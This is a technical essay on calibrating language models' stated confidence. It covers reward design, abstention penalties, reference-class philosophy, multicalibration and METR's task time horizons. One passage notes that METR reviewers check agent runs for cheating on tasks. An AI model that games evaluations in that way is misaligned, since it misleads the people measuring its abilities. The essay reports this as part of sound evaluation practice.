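Studies of training provide better evidence of harm. Developers often train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates many answers, each answer gets a reward, and the training process adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In the most common version for mathematics, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

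Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*, gave a 7-billion-weight reasoning model further training of this kind. Its accuracy rose on all three mathematics tests for which they give detailed figures, but so did its calibration error:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.6% | 89.1% | 0.132 | 0.203 |
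| AIME 2024 | 39.8% | 47.9% | 0.095 | 0.108 |
| AIME 2025 | 29.3% | 37.3% | 0.155 | 0.195 |

Wang and colleagues' description of the result as overconfidence fits only the two hard AIME competitions. On the easier MATH-500, they calculated that none of the error came from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, either before or after training. All of the error there was underconfidence, and training increased it. The hard-easy effect therefore appears here too. The change on AIME 2024 is also small for a test with so few problems.

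In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) used right-or-wrong rewards to train three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on mathematics, then tested them on mathematics and on unfamiliar tasks, such as trivia and science questions. Training lowered the ECE of all three models on mathematics and raised it on the unfamiliar tasks, though one model's rose only from 0.49 to 0.50. Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics fell from 0.42 to 0.32 because its accuracy rose by 11 points while its confidence stayed close to 100%. On the unfamiliar tasks, its accuracy fell by four points and its ECE rose from 0.34 to 0.48.

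The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they make different comparisons:

| Study | Models | Source of confidence | Comparison | Effect on ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Six, about 32 billion weights | Stated range | Reasoning against ordinary models | Lower in nearly all cases |
| Michael and colleagues (LifeEval) | 11, from 8 billion weights to leading models of 2025 | Stated number | Reasoning against chat models | 0.037 against 0.150 |
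| Hiremath and Hiremath | One, 8 billion weights | Stated number | Heavy against light reasoning | 0.015 against 0.104 |
| Wang and colleagues | One, 7 billion weights | Trained predictor | After against before right-or-wrong training | Higher on mathematics |
| Lee and Lee | Three, 7 to 8 billion weights | Stated number | After against before right-or-wrong training | Lower on mathematics, higher elsewhere |

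Reasoning before answering seems to improve calibration, and *ConfidenceBench* also found that more reasoning effort generally helps. Rewarding only correct answers in training can undo some of this benefit, especially on tasks where the training doesn't raise accuracy. The findings conflict mainly on mathematics, where the studies measured confidence differently. Wang and colleagues used a separate predictor that reads the model's internal activity, while Lee and Lee used the confidence the model stated, and one measure can change without the other. Neither study provides much evidence about the size of the effect in the leading models of 2026, which are far larger than the models tested.

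### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reward, citing a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. If a right answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, then guessing is never worse than abstaining. An answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, so training pushes the model to give it. Benchmarks that count only right answers create the same incentive for developers.

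A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *c* points, and abstaining earns 0. If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, its expected score is

*q* − *c*(1 − *q*)

This is above zero only when *q* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). To make answering worthwhile only above some confidence *t*, we set *c*/(1 + *c*) = *t* and solve for the penalty:

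*c* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At a threshold of 90%, an answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1, so the model would score better by abstaining.

The invented assistant gave 140 answers with 95% confidence and got 126 right. It gave another 60 with 75% confidence and got 44 right. Abstaining on those 60 would lower its ordinary score from 170 to 126. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, the 60 answers would score 44 − 9 × 16 = −100, so it should clearly abstain on them. The other 140 would score 126 − 9 × 14 = 0. The assistant would gain nothing by answering those either, because it is right only 90% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and 90% is exactly the break-even threshold. A penalty can reward a model for abstaining at the right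 time, but the model needs accurate confidence to benefit.

Letting models decline to answer does little to improve the accuracy of some models' answers. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) gave models hard questions and let them choose which to answer. Gemini 3.0 Flash was 52.4% accurate when it had to answer every question and 52.5% accurate on the questions it chose to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 32.2%, and to 41.5% when the prompt asked it to consider its confidence, its ability and the effort required before deciding whether to answer.

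### Adding calibration to the reward

An abstention penalty checks only whether confidence is above or below one threshold. Training can instead reward the stated number directly. Damani and colleagues do this in a method called RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score from the usual reward. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *p* is the stated confidence, then

reward = *z* − (*z* − *p*)²

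| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9975 | −0.9025 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

If the answer has a probability *q* of being right, the expected reward works out as

*q*² − (*p* − *q*)²

As with the Brier score, the best policy is to state *p* = *q*. The expected reward is then *q*², which still grows as the answer becomes more likely to be right. In theory, then, a model gains no reward by choosing a worse answer in order to be well calibrated. For an answer with a 30% chance of being right, the expected reward is −0.4 if the model claims certainty and 0.09 if it states 30%. A plain right-or-wrong reward would give 0.3 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on the stated number.

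In Lee and Lee's method, RL-ARC, the model outputs *r*, its confidence that its reasoning is sound, as well as *p*, its confidence in its answer. When the answer is right, the penalty is λ(*p* − *r*)², which penalizes high confidence in the answer when confidence in the reasoning is low. When the answer is wrong, the penalty is λ*r*². The weight λ may differ between the two cases.

The extra terms have a side effect. If both weights are the same, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating

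*p* = *q* / (1 + λ*q*(1 − *q*))

which is always a little below the true probability when the outcome is uncertain. With λ = 1, an answer with an even chance should get a confidence of 40%. The reward is therefore no longer proper in the sense of the previous section. That may be useful in practice, since it pushes against the overconfidence that models usually have on unfamiliar tasks.

Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with each reward:

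| Training | Mathematics: accuracy | ECE | Unfamiliar tasks: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 0.42 | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 66.6% | 0.32 | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| RLCR | 66.0% | 0.16 | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| RL-ARC | 66.1% | 0.15 | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

Both calibration rewards lowered accuracy on mathematics very little and greatly reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks. But on those tasks they hardly improved how well the model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.65 before any of this training and 0.66 after RLCR. Most of the improvement on unfamiliar tasks therefore seems to come from the model stating lower confidence in general. RLCR's Brier score on these tasks was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating 51% confidence every time.

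A separately trained predictor generalized even less well. It distinguished the conventionally trained Qwen3-8B's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.83 on mathematics, as good as RL-ARC, but only 0.57 on unfamiliar tasks, not far above chance.

Wang and colleagues are more sceptical of Brier-style rewards. When they gave the calibration term more weight, their model became better calibrated but less accurate. RLCR also did worse overall than ordinary training in their tests, although they used stated numbers for one model and a trained predictor for the other. In their own method, a predictor estimates at several points in a trace how likely the model is to reach the right answer. The reward grows with the gap between promising and unpromising points, so the predictor has to rank them correctly but doesn't have to match an exact probability. This method had the best calibration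 of those they compared on both AIME competitions, but they have shown this only for a model with 7 billion weights.

### Recall and reasoning

Stated confidence may also be more informative for some kinds of task than others. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested 12 models on 38 tasks, from naming chemical elements to advanced mathematics. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as its own ability and the effort the task took. The researchers measured how well each rating separated right answers from wrong ones.

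Failures were easier to predict on tasks that mainly required recalling or recognizing facts than on tasks with several steps of reasoning, even after controlling for difficulty. Among the reasoning tasks, failures were more predictable on the easier ones. Ratings of confidence and ability often predicted failures best on recall tasks, while ratings of effort usually did so on reasoning tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model can fail to recall a fact without any sign of difficulty, whereas a long and difficult derivation gives more opportunities for mistakes.

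The division between recall and reasoning is fairly rough. Three other language models sorted the tasks into categories, and their labels agreed only moderately. The results of Yoon and colleagues don't fit the division neatly either. R1-Distill-Qwen's confidence had an AUROC of 0.78 on TriviaQA, which is mostly recall, and 0.84 on the mathematics questions of the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro. The multiple-choice format probably helped on MMLU-Pro, because a model can lower its confidence when the answer it calculates isn't among the options. On the mathematics questions of SuperGPQA, another multiple-choice exam, the AUROC was only 0.68. Even that figure may be too optimistic for open-ended problems, which have no list of options to expose a mistake.

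## Which tasks to count: the reference class problem

Suppose the invented assistant answers a new hard question and states a confidence of 95%. Its 200 test answers support more than one estimate of how likely the new answer is to be right:

| Answers counted | Number | Right | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 200 | 170 | 85% | 79.4% to 89.3% |
| 95% confidence | 140 | 126 | 90% | 83.9% to 93.9% |
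| Hard questions | 80 | 56 | 70% | 59.2% to 78.9% |
| Hard questions, 95% confidence | 30 | 21 | 70% | 52.1% to 83.3% |

The new answer fits all four descriptions. A *reference class* is the set of cases from which someone computes a rate to apply to a new case, and philosophers call the difficulty of choosing one the *reference class problem*. A user who acts only on answers at least 80% likely to be right would act on this one if they used the rate for all answers, but not if they used the rate for hard questions.

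The 30 hard questions answered with 95% confidence resemble the new case most closely, but they give the least precise estimate, with an interval 31 points wide compared with 10 for all 200 answers. If the user counted only the chemistry questions among them, perhaps 8 would remain, and 6 right out of 8 would give an interval from 41% to 93%. Adding more properties eventually leaves only the new answer, which nobody has marked yet.

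### The narrowest class with enough cases

The logician John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century. In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed an influential rule for choosing the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For the assistant, this means using the 30 hard questions, if 30 cases are enough. Reichenbach didn't specify what makes statistics reliable.

Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates the difficulty with a court case. In 1991, officers at New York's JFK airport caught Charles Shonubi with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total amount. The court first multiplied the amount from his last trip by eight, which used the narrowest possible class, Shonubi himself, and a single observation. That judgment was overturned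 for lack of "specific evidence". A later estimate used 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at JFK between his first and last known trips. But he also belonged to other classes that would each have given a different total: all smugglers at JFK, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, and toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, where he worked.

Reichenbach's rule also requires one class to be the narrowest. Suppose the assistant's records listed the results by difficulty and by confidence, but not by the two combined. Neither the 80 hard questions nor the 140 answers with 95% confidence would contain the other, so the rule wouldn't settle whether to use 70% or 90%. In such cases, Reichenbach advised drawing no conclusion and collecting data on the overlap.

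Sometimes the new case is the only one in the overlap between classes. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former boy scouts there paid, as did 2 of the 3 Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian former scout. The chance that he paid is 1%, 90% or 67%, depending on the class. But these particular counts show that he must have paid. If he hadn't, the nine paying scouts and two paying Canadians would be 11 different people, and only 10 people paid. This isn't clear from the rates alone, so it helps to check the original counts before choosing between rates.

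To avoid needless narrowing, the philosopher Wesley Salmon recommended using the broadest class that is *homogeneous*, meaning that no further property divides it into parts with different rates. The assistant is right on 95% of routine questions and 70% of hard ones, so difficulty matters. Among the hard questions, however, stated confidence seems to make no difference. The assistant got 21 out of 30 right when it stated 95% confidence and 35 out of 50 right when it stated 75%, and both are 70%. Salmon's condition therefore favours using all 80 hard questions, which gives the same estimate as either group alone, with a narrower interval.

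But these samples are too small to show that confidence is irrelevant. The results are compatible with a true difference of 20 points in either direction. More generally, Roth and Tolbert point out that homogeneity has to hold for every possible way of dividing the class. No finite amount of data can confirm that.

Defining probability differently doesn't remove the problem either. The philosopher Alan Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that the problem affects every theory of probability informative enough to guide reasoning and decisions. A theory that defines probability as a person's degree of belief, and allows any degree, needs no reference class, but it also gives no reason to prefer 70% to 90%.

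Hájek thinks part of the problem goes away if every probability is a probability *given* something. For example, an assistant's answer could be 70% likely to be right given that the question is hard, and 90% likely given that the assistant is 95% confident. These figures don't contradict each other, because they are conditional on different things. He concedes that this doesn't settle which of them a person should use when making a decision.

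### Reliabilism and the generality problem

Reliabilism, the view that a good record can justify a belief, has the same difficulty. *Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) summarises Alvin Goldman's version, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The process doesn't have to be infallible. Goldman compares it to a reliable espresso machine, whose good cup today makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, unlike a lucky cup from an unreliable machine.

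Conee and Feldman (1998) object that the theory is incomplete until someone specifies the process. In their opening example, a man named Smith sees a maple tree near a house and comes to believe that it is there. Their objection, known as the *generality problem*, has five steps:

1. Whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the process that produced it.
2. Reliability is a tendency across many uses, but the particular events in Smith's eyes and brain happened only once. Reliability therefore belongs to a general type of process.
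3. Every particular process belongs to many types, and these types differ in reliability.
4. Reliabilism therefore gives no verdict on a belief until it has a rule for choosing the relevant type.
5. Nobody has found a principled rule that avoids choosing types that are too broad or too narrow.

A reliabilist can't reject step 1 without giving up reliabilism, and steps 2 and 3 are hard to deny. *The generality problem for reliabilism* illustrates step 3 with someone who forms a belief by seeing a computer. The process behind the belief is an instance of visual perception, of visual perception in favourable conditions, and of visual perception in favourable conditions at that exact place and time. In the continuation of the example on PhilArchive, the belief is moderately justified under the broadest type and highly justified under the middle one. It is impeccably justified under the narrowest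 if that type includes only one belief and that belief is true. Goldman himself noticed the problem in 1979.

The four rates for the assistant's new answer are a numerical version of step 3. The narrowest type would include only the new answer, so its reliability would be either 0% or 100%. That wouldn't help the user, who would have to know whether the answer was right to know the reliability.

Most replies therefore try to provide the missing rule. The philosopher Jack Lyons proposes classifying a process by its algorithm (the detailed procedure that turns inputs into outputs) and the values of the parameters that affect it. This looks easier for a language model than for a brain, because the developer has the program, the weights and the settings. The rule also excludes some irrelevant classes, such as answers to left-handed users, if handedness has no effect on the computation. It treats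 GPT-6 Astra in two different harnesses as two processes, which seems right because its ARC-AGI-3 scores in them are very different.

However, the assistant uses the same program, weights and settings for all 200 questions. If these are the algorithm and parameters, all its answers belong to one type. That type is 85% reliable on the test, but it would be 70% reliable on hard questions alone and 95% on routine ones, so someone still has to choose which questions to count.

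Including more parameters leads to the opposite problem. Suppose the parameters include every intermediate value the network computes while answering. At temperature zero, with software that runs the same way each time, these values determine the answer, so each question becomes its own type, with a reliability of 0% or 100%. A useful classification would include some internal differences and ignore others. Psychologists may be able to say which variables matter in people, but researchers haven't agreed on which ones matter in language models.

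Bishop argues that the generality problem arises whenever someone trusts a belief because they know the method behind it is reliable. Every plausible theory of justification has to account for such cases, he says, so the problem isn't only one for reliabilists. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagrees and describes the problem as specific to process reliabilism. Whichever philosopher is right, someone who trusts the assistant because of its 85% score is reasoning in the way Bishop describes and has to choose a reference class.

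### Other evidence of reliability

Durán and Formanek adapt reliabilism to computer simulations, which involve too many steps for anyone to check. They call the result *computational reliabilism*. Researchers can be justified in believing a simulation's results if the simulation is reliable, and there are four sources of evidence for that:

- checks that the software solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements
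- agreement between models built in different ways
- the past successes and failures of the methods
- expert knowledge

Unlike Goldman's version, their account expects researchers to have reasons for trusting these sources too.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and argues that a high score isn't enough. His example is a network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained to sort photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals. Durán treats its AUROC of 0.954 as 95% accuracy, but AUROC measures how well the network separates the two groups, not the share of photographs it labels correctly. He objects that criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and that facial features alone can't justify believing that someone is a criminal, however well the network sorts the photographs.

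He also warns that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, was reportedly successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched the local doctors' best judgment. The gap is a good reason to check before applying a rate from American patients to patients elsewhere, although agreement with doctors isn't the same as being right.

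This kind of evidence can help a user decide whether an old record applies to a new case, but someone still has to choose the reference class. Durán quotes the philosopher William Alston's description of a reliable instrument as one that usually gives good results over "an appropriate range of cases", which doesn't settle which range is appropriate. Durán also leaves open how to weigh different kinds of evidence when they conflict.

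### Whether deep learning avoids the problem

A neural network can use thousands of properties at once, so perhaps nobody needs to choose a class by hand. The usual obstacle is *overfitting*, where a statistical model with many variables and few cases can match accidental patterns in its data and then predict new cases badly. This is another form of the trade-off between a class that fits the new case and a class with enough members.

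Buchholz argues that some deep networks avoid this trade-off when they have enough data. An input with many features corresponds to a narrow class, and many examples make the statistics reliable. Training also tends to find simple solutions, which give little or no weight to irrelevant features. He connects this with Salmon's homogeneity. His evidence is that some very large networks match their training examples perfectly and still predict new ones well, contrary to what older textbooks suggest.

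His claim holds only in certain situations. Training can end in a poor solution, and tiny changes to an input can fool some networks. He also assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. These conditions are hard to meet when predicting a language model's mistakes. A benchmark with 200 marked answers isn't a large dataset, and the predictor that Lee and Lee trained on mathematics was only slightly better than chance on unfamiliar tasks.

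Roth and Tolbert reject Buchholz's conclusion because equally accurate networks often make different predictions about the same case. The disagreement is partly about what would count as a solution. Buchholz wants accurate predictions, and two networks can both be accurate overall while making different predictions about some cases. But a user who wants the probability that one particular answer is right needs to know which network's prediction to use, and their equal accuracy gives no reason to choose one over the other.

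### Multicalibration

Instead of choosing one reference class, a tester can require the stated probabilities to be accurate in many classes at once. *Multicalibration*, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, means calibration within each of many groups of cases, which may overlap. For every group *g* and every confidence *p* that the system uses, it requires

P(right | confidence = *p*, case in *g*) ≈ *p*

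The assistant fails this test badly. When it states 95% confidence, it is right 90% of the time overall, but 95.5% of the time on routine questions and 70% on hard ones, so almost all of its overconfidence comes from the hard questions.

The standard way to fix this is to change the probabilities after the system has answered, without changing the system itself. The procedure needs a set of groups and a set of marked answers:

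1. For each combination of a group and a confidence level, compare the confidence with the share of answers that are right.
2. Square each gap and multiply it by the combination's share of all answers. The result is the *patch value*.
3. In the combination with the highest patch value, replace the confidence with the observed rate.
4. Repeat until the calibration error in every group is acceptably small.

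With three groups (all questions, routine questions and hard questions), the assistant's results give these patch values:

| Group and confidence | Answers | Share right | Gap in points | Patch value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, 95% | 30 | 70.0% | 25.0 | 0.0094 |
| All, 95% | 140 | 90.0% | 5.0 | 0.0018 |
| Routine, 75% | 10 | 90.0% | 15.0 | 0.0011 |
| Hard, 75% | 50 | 70.0% | 5.0 | 0.0006 |
| All, 75% | 60 | 73.3% | 1.7 | 0.0001 |
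| Routine, 95% | 110 | 95.5% | 0.5 | below 0.0001 |

The first patch therefore lowers the confidence of the 30 hard answers from 95% to 70%. The Brier score falls from 0.1235 to 0.1141. The difference is exactly the patch value, because the patch removes the part of the Brier penalty that comes from the gap between confidence and the observed rate. Every patch lowers the Brier score on the marked answers, and the score can't go below zero, so the improvements must eventually become negligible if patching continues.

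The patch also makes the stated confidence more useful. Before the patch, no confidence threshold could bring the error rate below 10%. Now the 110 answers that remain at 95% confidence are all routine, and 5 of them (4.5%) are wrong. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be about 10%.

The next patch would raise the confidence of the 10 routine answers from 75% to 90%, because 9 of them are right. But the Wilson interval for 9 out of 10 runs from 60% to 98%, so 75% might have been accurate. Patching small groups can easily fit chance patterns, so a tester should check the new probabilities on a separate set of answers.

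### What happens when two predictors disagree

Multicalibration doesn't guarantee a single correct probability for each answer. We can build two simple predictors from the assistant's test results. The confidence predictor gives 90% to every answer with 95% confidence and 73.3% to the others. The difficulty predictor gives 95% to answers to routine questions and 70% to answers to hard ones. Both average 85%, and both are perfectly calibrated on the test as a whole. Yet the new answer gets 90% from the confidence predictor and 70% from the difficulty predictor.

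Roth and Tolbert distinguish the problem of choosing a probability for one case from what they call the *reference class problem at scale*. This second problem arises when two predictors both match the results in every class checked so far but often disagree with each other. They argue that data can resolve such disagreements, because the cases on which the predictors disagree form a new class to check.

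Let ε be the smallest difference that matters, such as 0.05, and suppose that the predictors differ by more than ε on at least a share ε of cases. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Divide these cases into two sets, according to which predictor gives the higher probability. At least one set contains a share of ε/2 or more of all cases.
2. Within that set, the average probabilities from the two predictors differ by more than ε.
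3. The actual rate in the set is a single number, so it can't be within ε/2 of both averages.
4. At least one predictor is therefore off by more than ε/2 in a fairly large class. A patch makes it more accurate.

Repeating these steps eventually removes most of the disagreement. Each patch lowers a predictor's Brier score by an amount at least proportional to ε³, so the number of patches is at most proportional to 1/ε³.

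Of the two simple predictors, the confidence predictor gives the higher probability to the 30 hard questions answered with 95% confidence. The assistant got 70% of these right, and the interval of 52% to 83% excludes the predictor's 90%, so the confidence predictor needs a patch. Reichenbach's rule picked out the same class, but here the predictors' disagreement identified it without anyone having to argue for it. The difficulty predictor gives the higher probability, 95% rather than 73.3%, to the 10 routine questions answered with 75% confidence. The interval for these questions includes both figures, so 10 answers can't show which predictor is wrong.

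Real applications may need much more data. In Roth and Tolbert's example, the predictors start with a Brier score of at most 0.1. Making them agree to within 5 points on 95% of cases, with 95% certainty, takes on the order of 34,000 marked cases. Humanity's Last Exam has only 2,500 questions. The marked cases also have to be a random sample of the cases that matter, and few benchmarks are.

Roth and Tolbert don't claim to have solved the problem for a single case. If two predictors agree on 95% of cases, the new answer may be among the other 5%. Even if they agree about the new answer, both may fail to account for something relevant. For example, after patching, both could give it a 70% chance of being correct, although the assistant gets 95% of hard chemistry questions right and this is a chemistry question. Their result shows only that two predictors can't keep making very different predictions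 for many cases and remain equally well supported by the data.

### Who chooses the groups

Someone also has to choose which groups to check. Comparing predictors finds some groups automatically, but it can't find groups defined by a property that neither predictor uses. A developer could also choose only groups in which the system already does well. The resulting claim of multicalibration would be true but not very informative.

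Calibration guarantees can be weaker for rare groups than for common ones. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) uses a common definition of multicalibration, in which the squared calibration error allowed in a group is a constant α divided by the group's share of all cases. If α is 0.001, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy can be about 4.5 percentage points in a group with half the cases. In a group with 1% of the cases, it can be about 32 points, so a predictor could meet the definition and still be badly calibrated for a rare disease.

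Adding groups doesn't always help either. Fedorova and colleagues prove that new groups can improve the final Brier score only if they reveal errors that the existing groups miss, and that even this doesn't guarantee an improvement. In one of their examples, three equally common cases have true probabilities of 1, 0 and 0.6. Adding a group that contains all three cases changes the first patch, which then leaves every case with a score of 0.8. The tolerance is loose enough for the procedure to stop there, with a worse result than without the extra group.

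### Groups based on the reasoning trace

Most groups are based on features of the question, such as its subject or difficulty. Fedorova and colleagues also used groups based on how the model reasoned. They tested this with the open model Qwen3-8B on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and two sets of trivia questions, TriviaQA and PopQA.

The model answered each question once, at temperature zero. In a separate request, it judged whether its answer was correct by replying "True" or "False". The initial confidence was the probability it gave "True" relative to "False". Software grouped the questions by similarity, producing 39 topics for MMLU. Another model, Gemma4-31B, read the reasoning traces without seeing the marks and answered ten yes-or-no questions about each trace, including whether it expressed uncertainty, treated at least two answers as plausible, corrected an earlier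 claim, or checked a step independently.

One result shows how much a topic group can hide. After calibration within topics, the researchers looked at MMLU answers about computer security with a confidence between 70% and 80%:

| Answers | Average confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76.1% | 74.7% |
| The trace treats several answers as plausible | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Other answers | 76.4% | 90.6% |

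The topic looks well calibrated only because overconfidence in one group cancels out underconfidence in the other. The percentages correspond to 17 right out of 34 and 48 right out of 53, and their Wilson intervals don't overlap. But Fedorova and colleagues chose this example from many combinations of topic, confidence and trace as an illustration, so the usual gap may be smaller.

The Brier scores on answers that they hadn't used for patching are better evidence. In the table, the score for always stating the overall accuracy is calculated from the model's accuracy, and the other scores are the published ones:

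| Method | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always state the overall accuracy | 0.139 | 0.186 | 0.236 | 0.166 |
| Calibrate all answers together | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| Calibrate within topics | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| Calibrate within trace groups | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| Use both kinds of group | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |
| Reduction from adding trace groups to topics | 11.3% | 15.0% | 12.4% | 4.5% |

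On the two exam benchmarks, the model's own true-or-false judgment barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Even after calibration, it was hardly better than stating the overall accuracy every time. The trace groups added much more information, and they were more useful than the topics on all four benchmarks except PopQA. Adding trace groups didn't clearly improve or worsen calibration within topics, so most of the benefit came from separating better and worse answers on the same topic.

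The method only requires that features of a trace, such as expressed uncertainty, be associated with mistakes. The trace doesn't have to describe accurately how the model reached its answer. But the labels depend on which model reads the traces. When the much smaller Qwen3-4B read them, adding trace groups still lowered the Brier score on every benchmark, but by less on the two exams and TriviaQA. The method also needs access to the traces, which some developers of leading models hide, and Fedorova and colleagues tested it on answers from only one fairly small model.

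It also needs marked answers that represent the intended use. Probabilities calibrated on PopQA, where the model was right only 21% of the time, had a Brier score of 0.269 when applied to MMLU, where it was right 83% of the time. This was worse than the 0.233 for uncalibrated confidence. Using both kinds of group beat uncalibrated confidence in the other 11 transfers between benchmarks, and beat using topics alone in all 12. Groups based on how a model reasons may therefore apply more widely than groups based on subject, but the rates within them can still change with the questions.

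## Error rates that depend on how hard the task is

The invented assistant gets 70% of hard questions right, but some hard questions are harder than others. Narrower groups would separate them, but each group would contain fewer answers. Another approach is to score every task's difficulty and fit a curve relating difficulty to success rate. Every result then helps determine the same curve, and a user can look up the success rate for any difficulty.

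The mixed models described earlier estimate difficulty from how AI systems do on each question. METR, a research nonprofit, measures it separately by timing how long skilled people take. Its original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% *time horizon*, which is how long people take on tasks that a system completes in half of its attempts. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

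### From timed people to a curve

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Their description and METR's own give the following procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
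2. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock, usually about four times in total. The task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no valid measurement and uses an expert's figure instead.
3. The AI system attempts each task in six separate runs. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
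4. METR fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve of the mixed models, to the successes and failures. The logarithm of human time takes the place of difficulty.
5. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which the curve crosses those success rates.

If *H* is the 50% horizon and *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* log₂(*H*/*t*)))

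The slope *b* is the amount by which the log-odds of success rise each time the task gets half as long.

### The curve for Claude Mythos Preview

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The model's 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, and its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours. If we treat the 50% horizon as exactly 16 hours, these two points determine the whole curve.

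Sixteen hours is 5.16 times as long as 3 hours 6 minutes, or 2.37 doublings. The log-odds are 0 at 50% and ln 4 = 1.386 at 80%, so *b* = 1.386 / 2.37 = 0.585. A one-hour task is four doublings below 16 hours. Its log-odds are therefore 4 × 0.585 = 2.34, which corresponds to a success rate of 91%. Other lengths work the same way:

| Human time | Success rate on the curve | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
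| 4 minutes | 99% | 1% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 5% |
| 1 hour | 91% | 9% |
| 3 hours 6 minutes | 80% | 20% |
| 8 hours | 64% | 36% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 32 hours | 36% | 64% |

The curve reaches 99% success only for tasks of about 4 minutes, and the data can't support that extrapolation. It assumes that every halving of a task's length cuts the odds of failure by the same 44%. Showing an error rate below 1% takes about 300 independent tasks without a failure, but METR's whole suite has 228 tasks of all lengths. Repeated runs of the same task add little because their results aren't independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a system's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected from independent runs.

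The 99% figure also depends heavily on the 50% horizon of 16 hours, which is uncertain. If the true 50% horizon were 32 hours and the 80% horizon stayed the same, the curve would be shallower and would reach 99% at about 50 seconds instead of 4 minutes. A better result on long tasks would thus make the model look worse on short ones, only because of the shape of the curve. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine how difficulty rises with the time a task takes humans, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Shortening a task from 30 minutes to 4 may therefore reduce errors much less than the table suggests.

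Even a well-measured point on the curve is an average over tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For a particular two-hour task, the chance of success could be close to 0% or 100%.

### Recent results and runs with cheating

The latest horizons are close to the limit of what METR's tasks can measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the exact number literally. A test can put an upper limit on a system's ability only if it includes tasks the system fails, and *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that Opus 4.6 solved some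 of the hardest tasks in the suite. METR now describes any measurement above 16 hours as unreliable.

Long tasks are scarce because they are expensive to build and to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, it had 31 tasks of eight hours or more but had measured human times for only five. The upper end of the curve therefore depends on a few tasks, and most of their human times are estimates.

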